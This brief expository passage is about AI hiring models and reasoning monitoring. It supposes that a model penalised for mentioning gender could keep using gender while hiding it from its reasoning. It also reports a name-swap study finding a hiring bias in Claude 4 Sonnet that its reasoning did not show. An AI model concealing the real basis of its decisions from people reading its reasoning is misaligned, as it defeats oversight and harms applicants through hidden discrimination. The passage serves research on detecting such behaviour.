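Something similar could happen with stereotypes. If a developer penalised a hiring model whenever its reasoning mentioned an applicant's gender, the model could learn to leave gender out of its reasoning while still using it to decide. Karvonen and Marks found a hiring bias in Claude 4 Sonnet that reading its reasoning wouldn't have revealed. They found it by swapping the names on the résumés and comparing the model's decisions.
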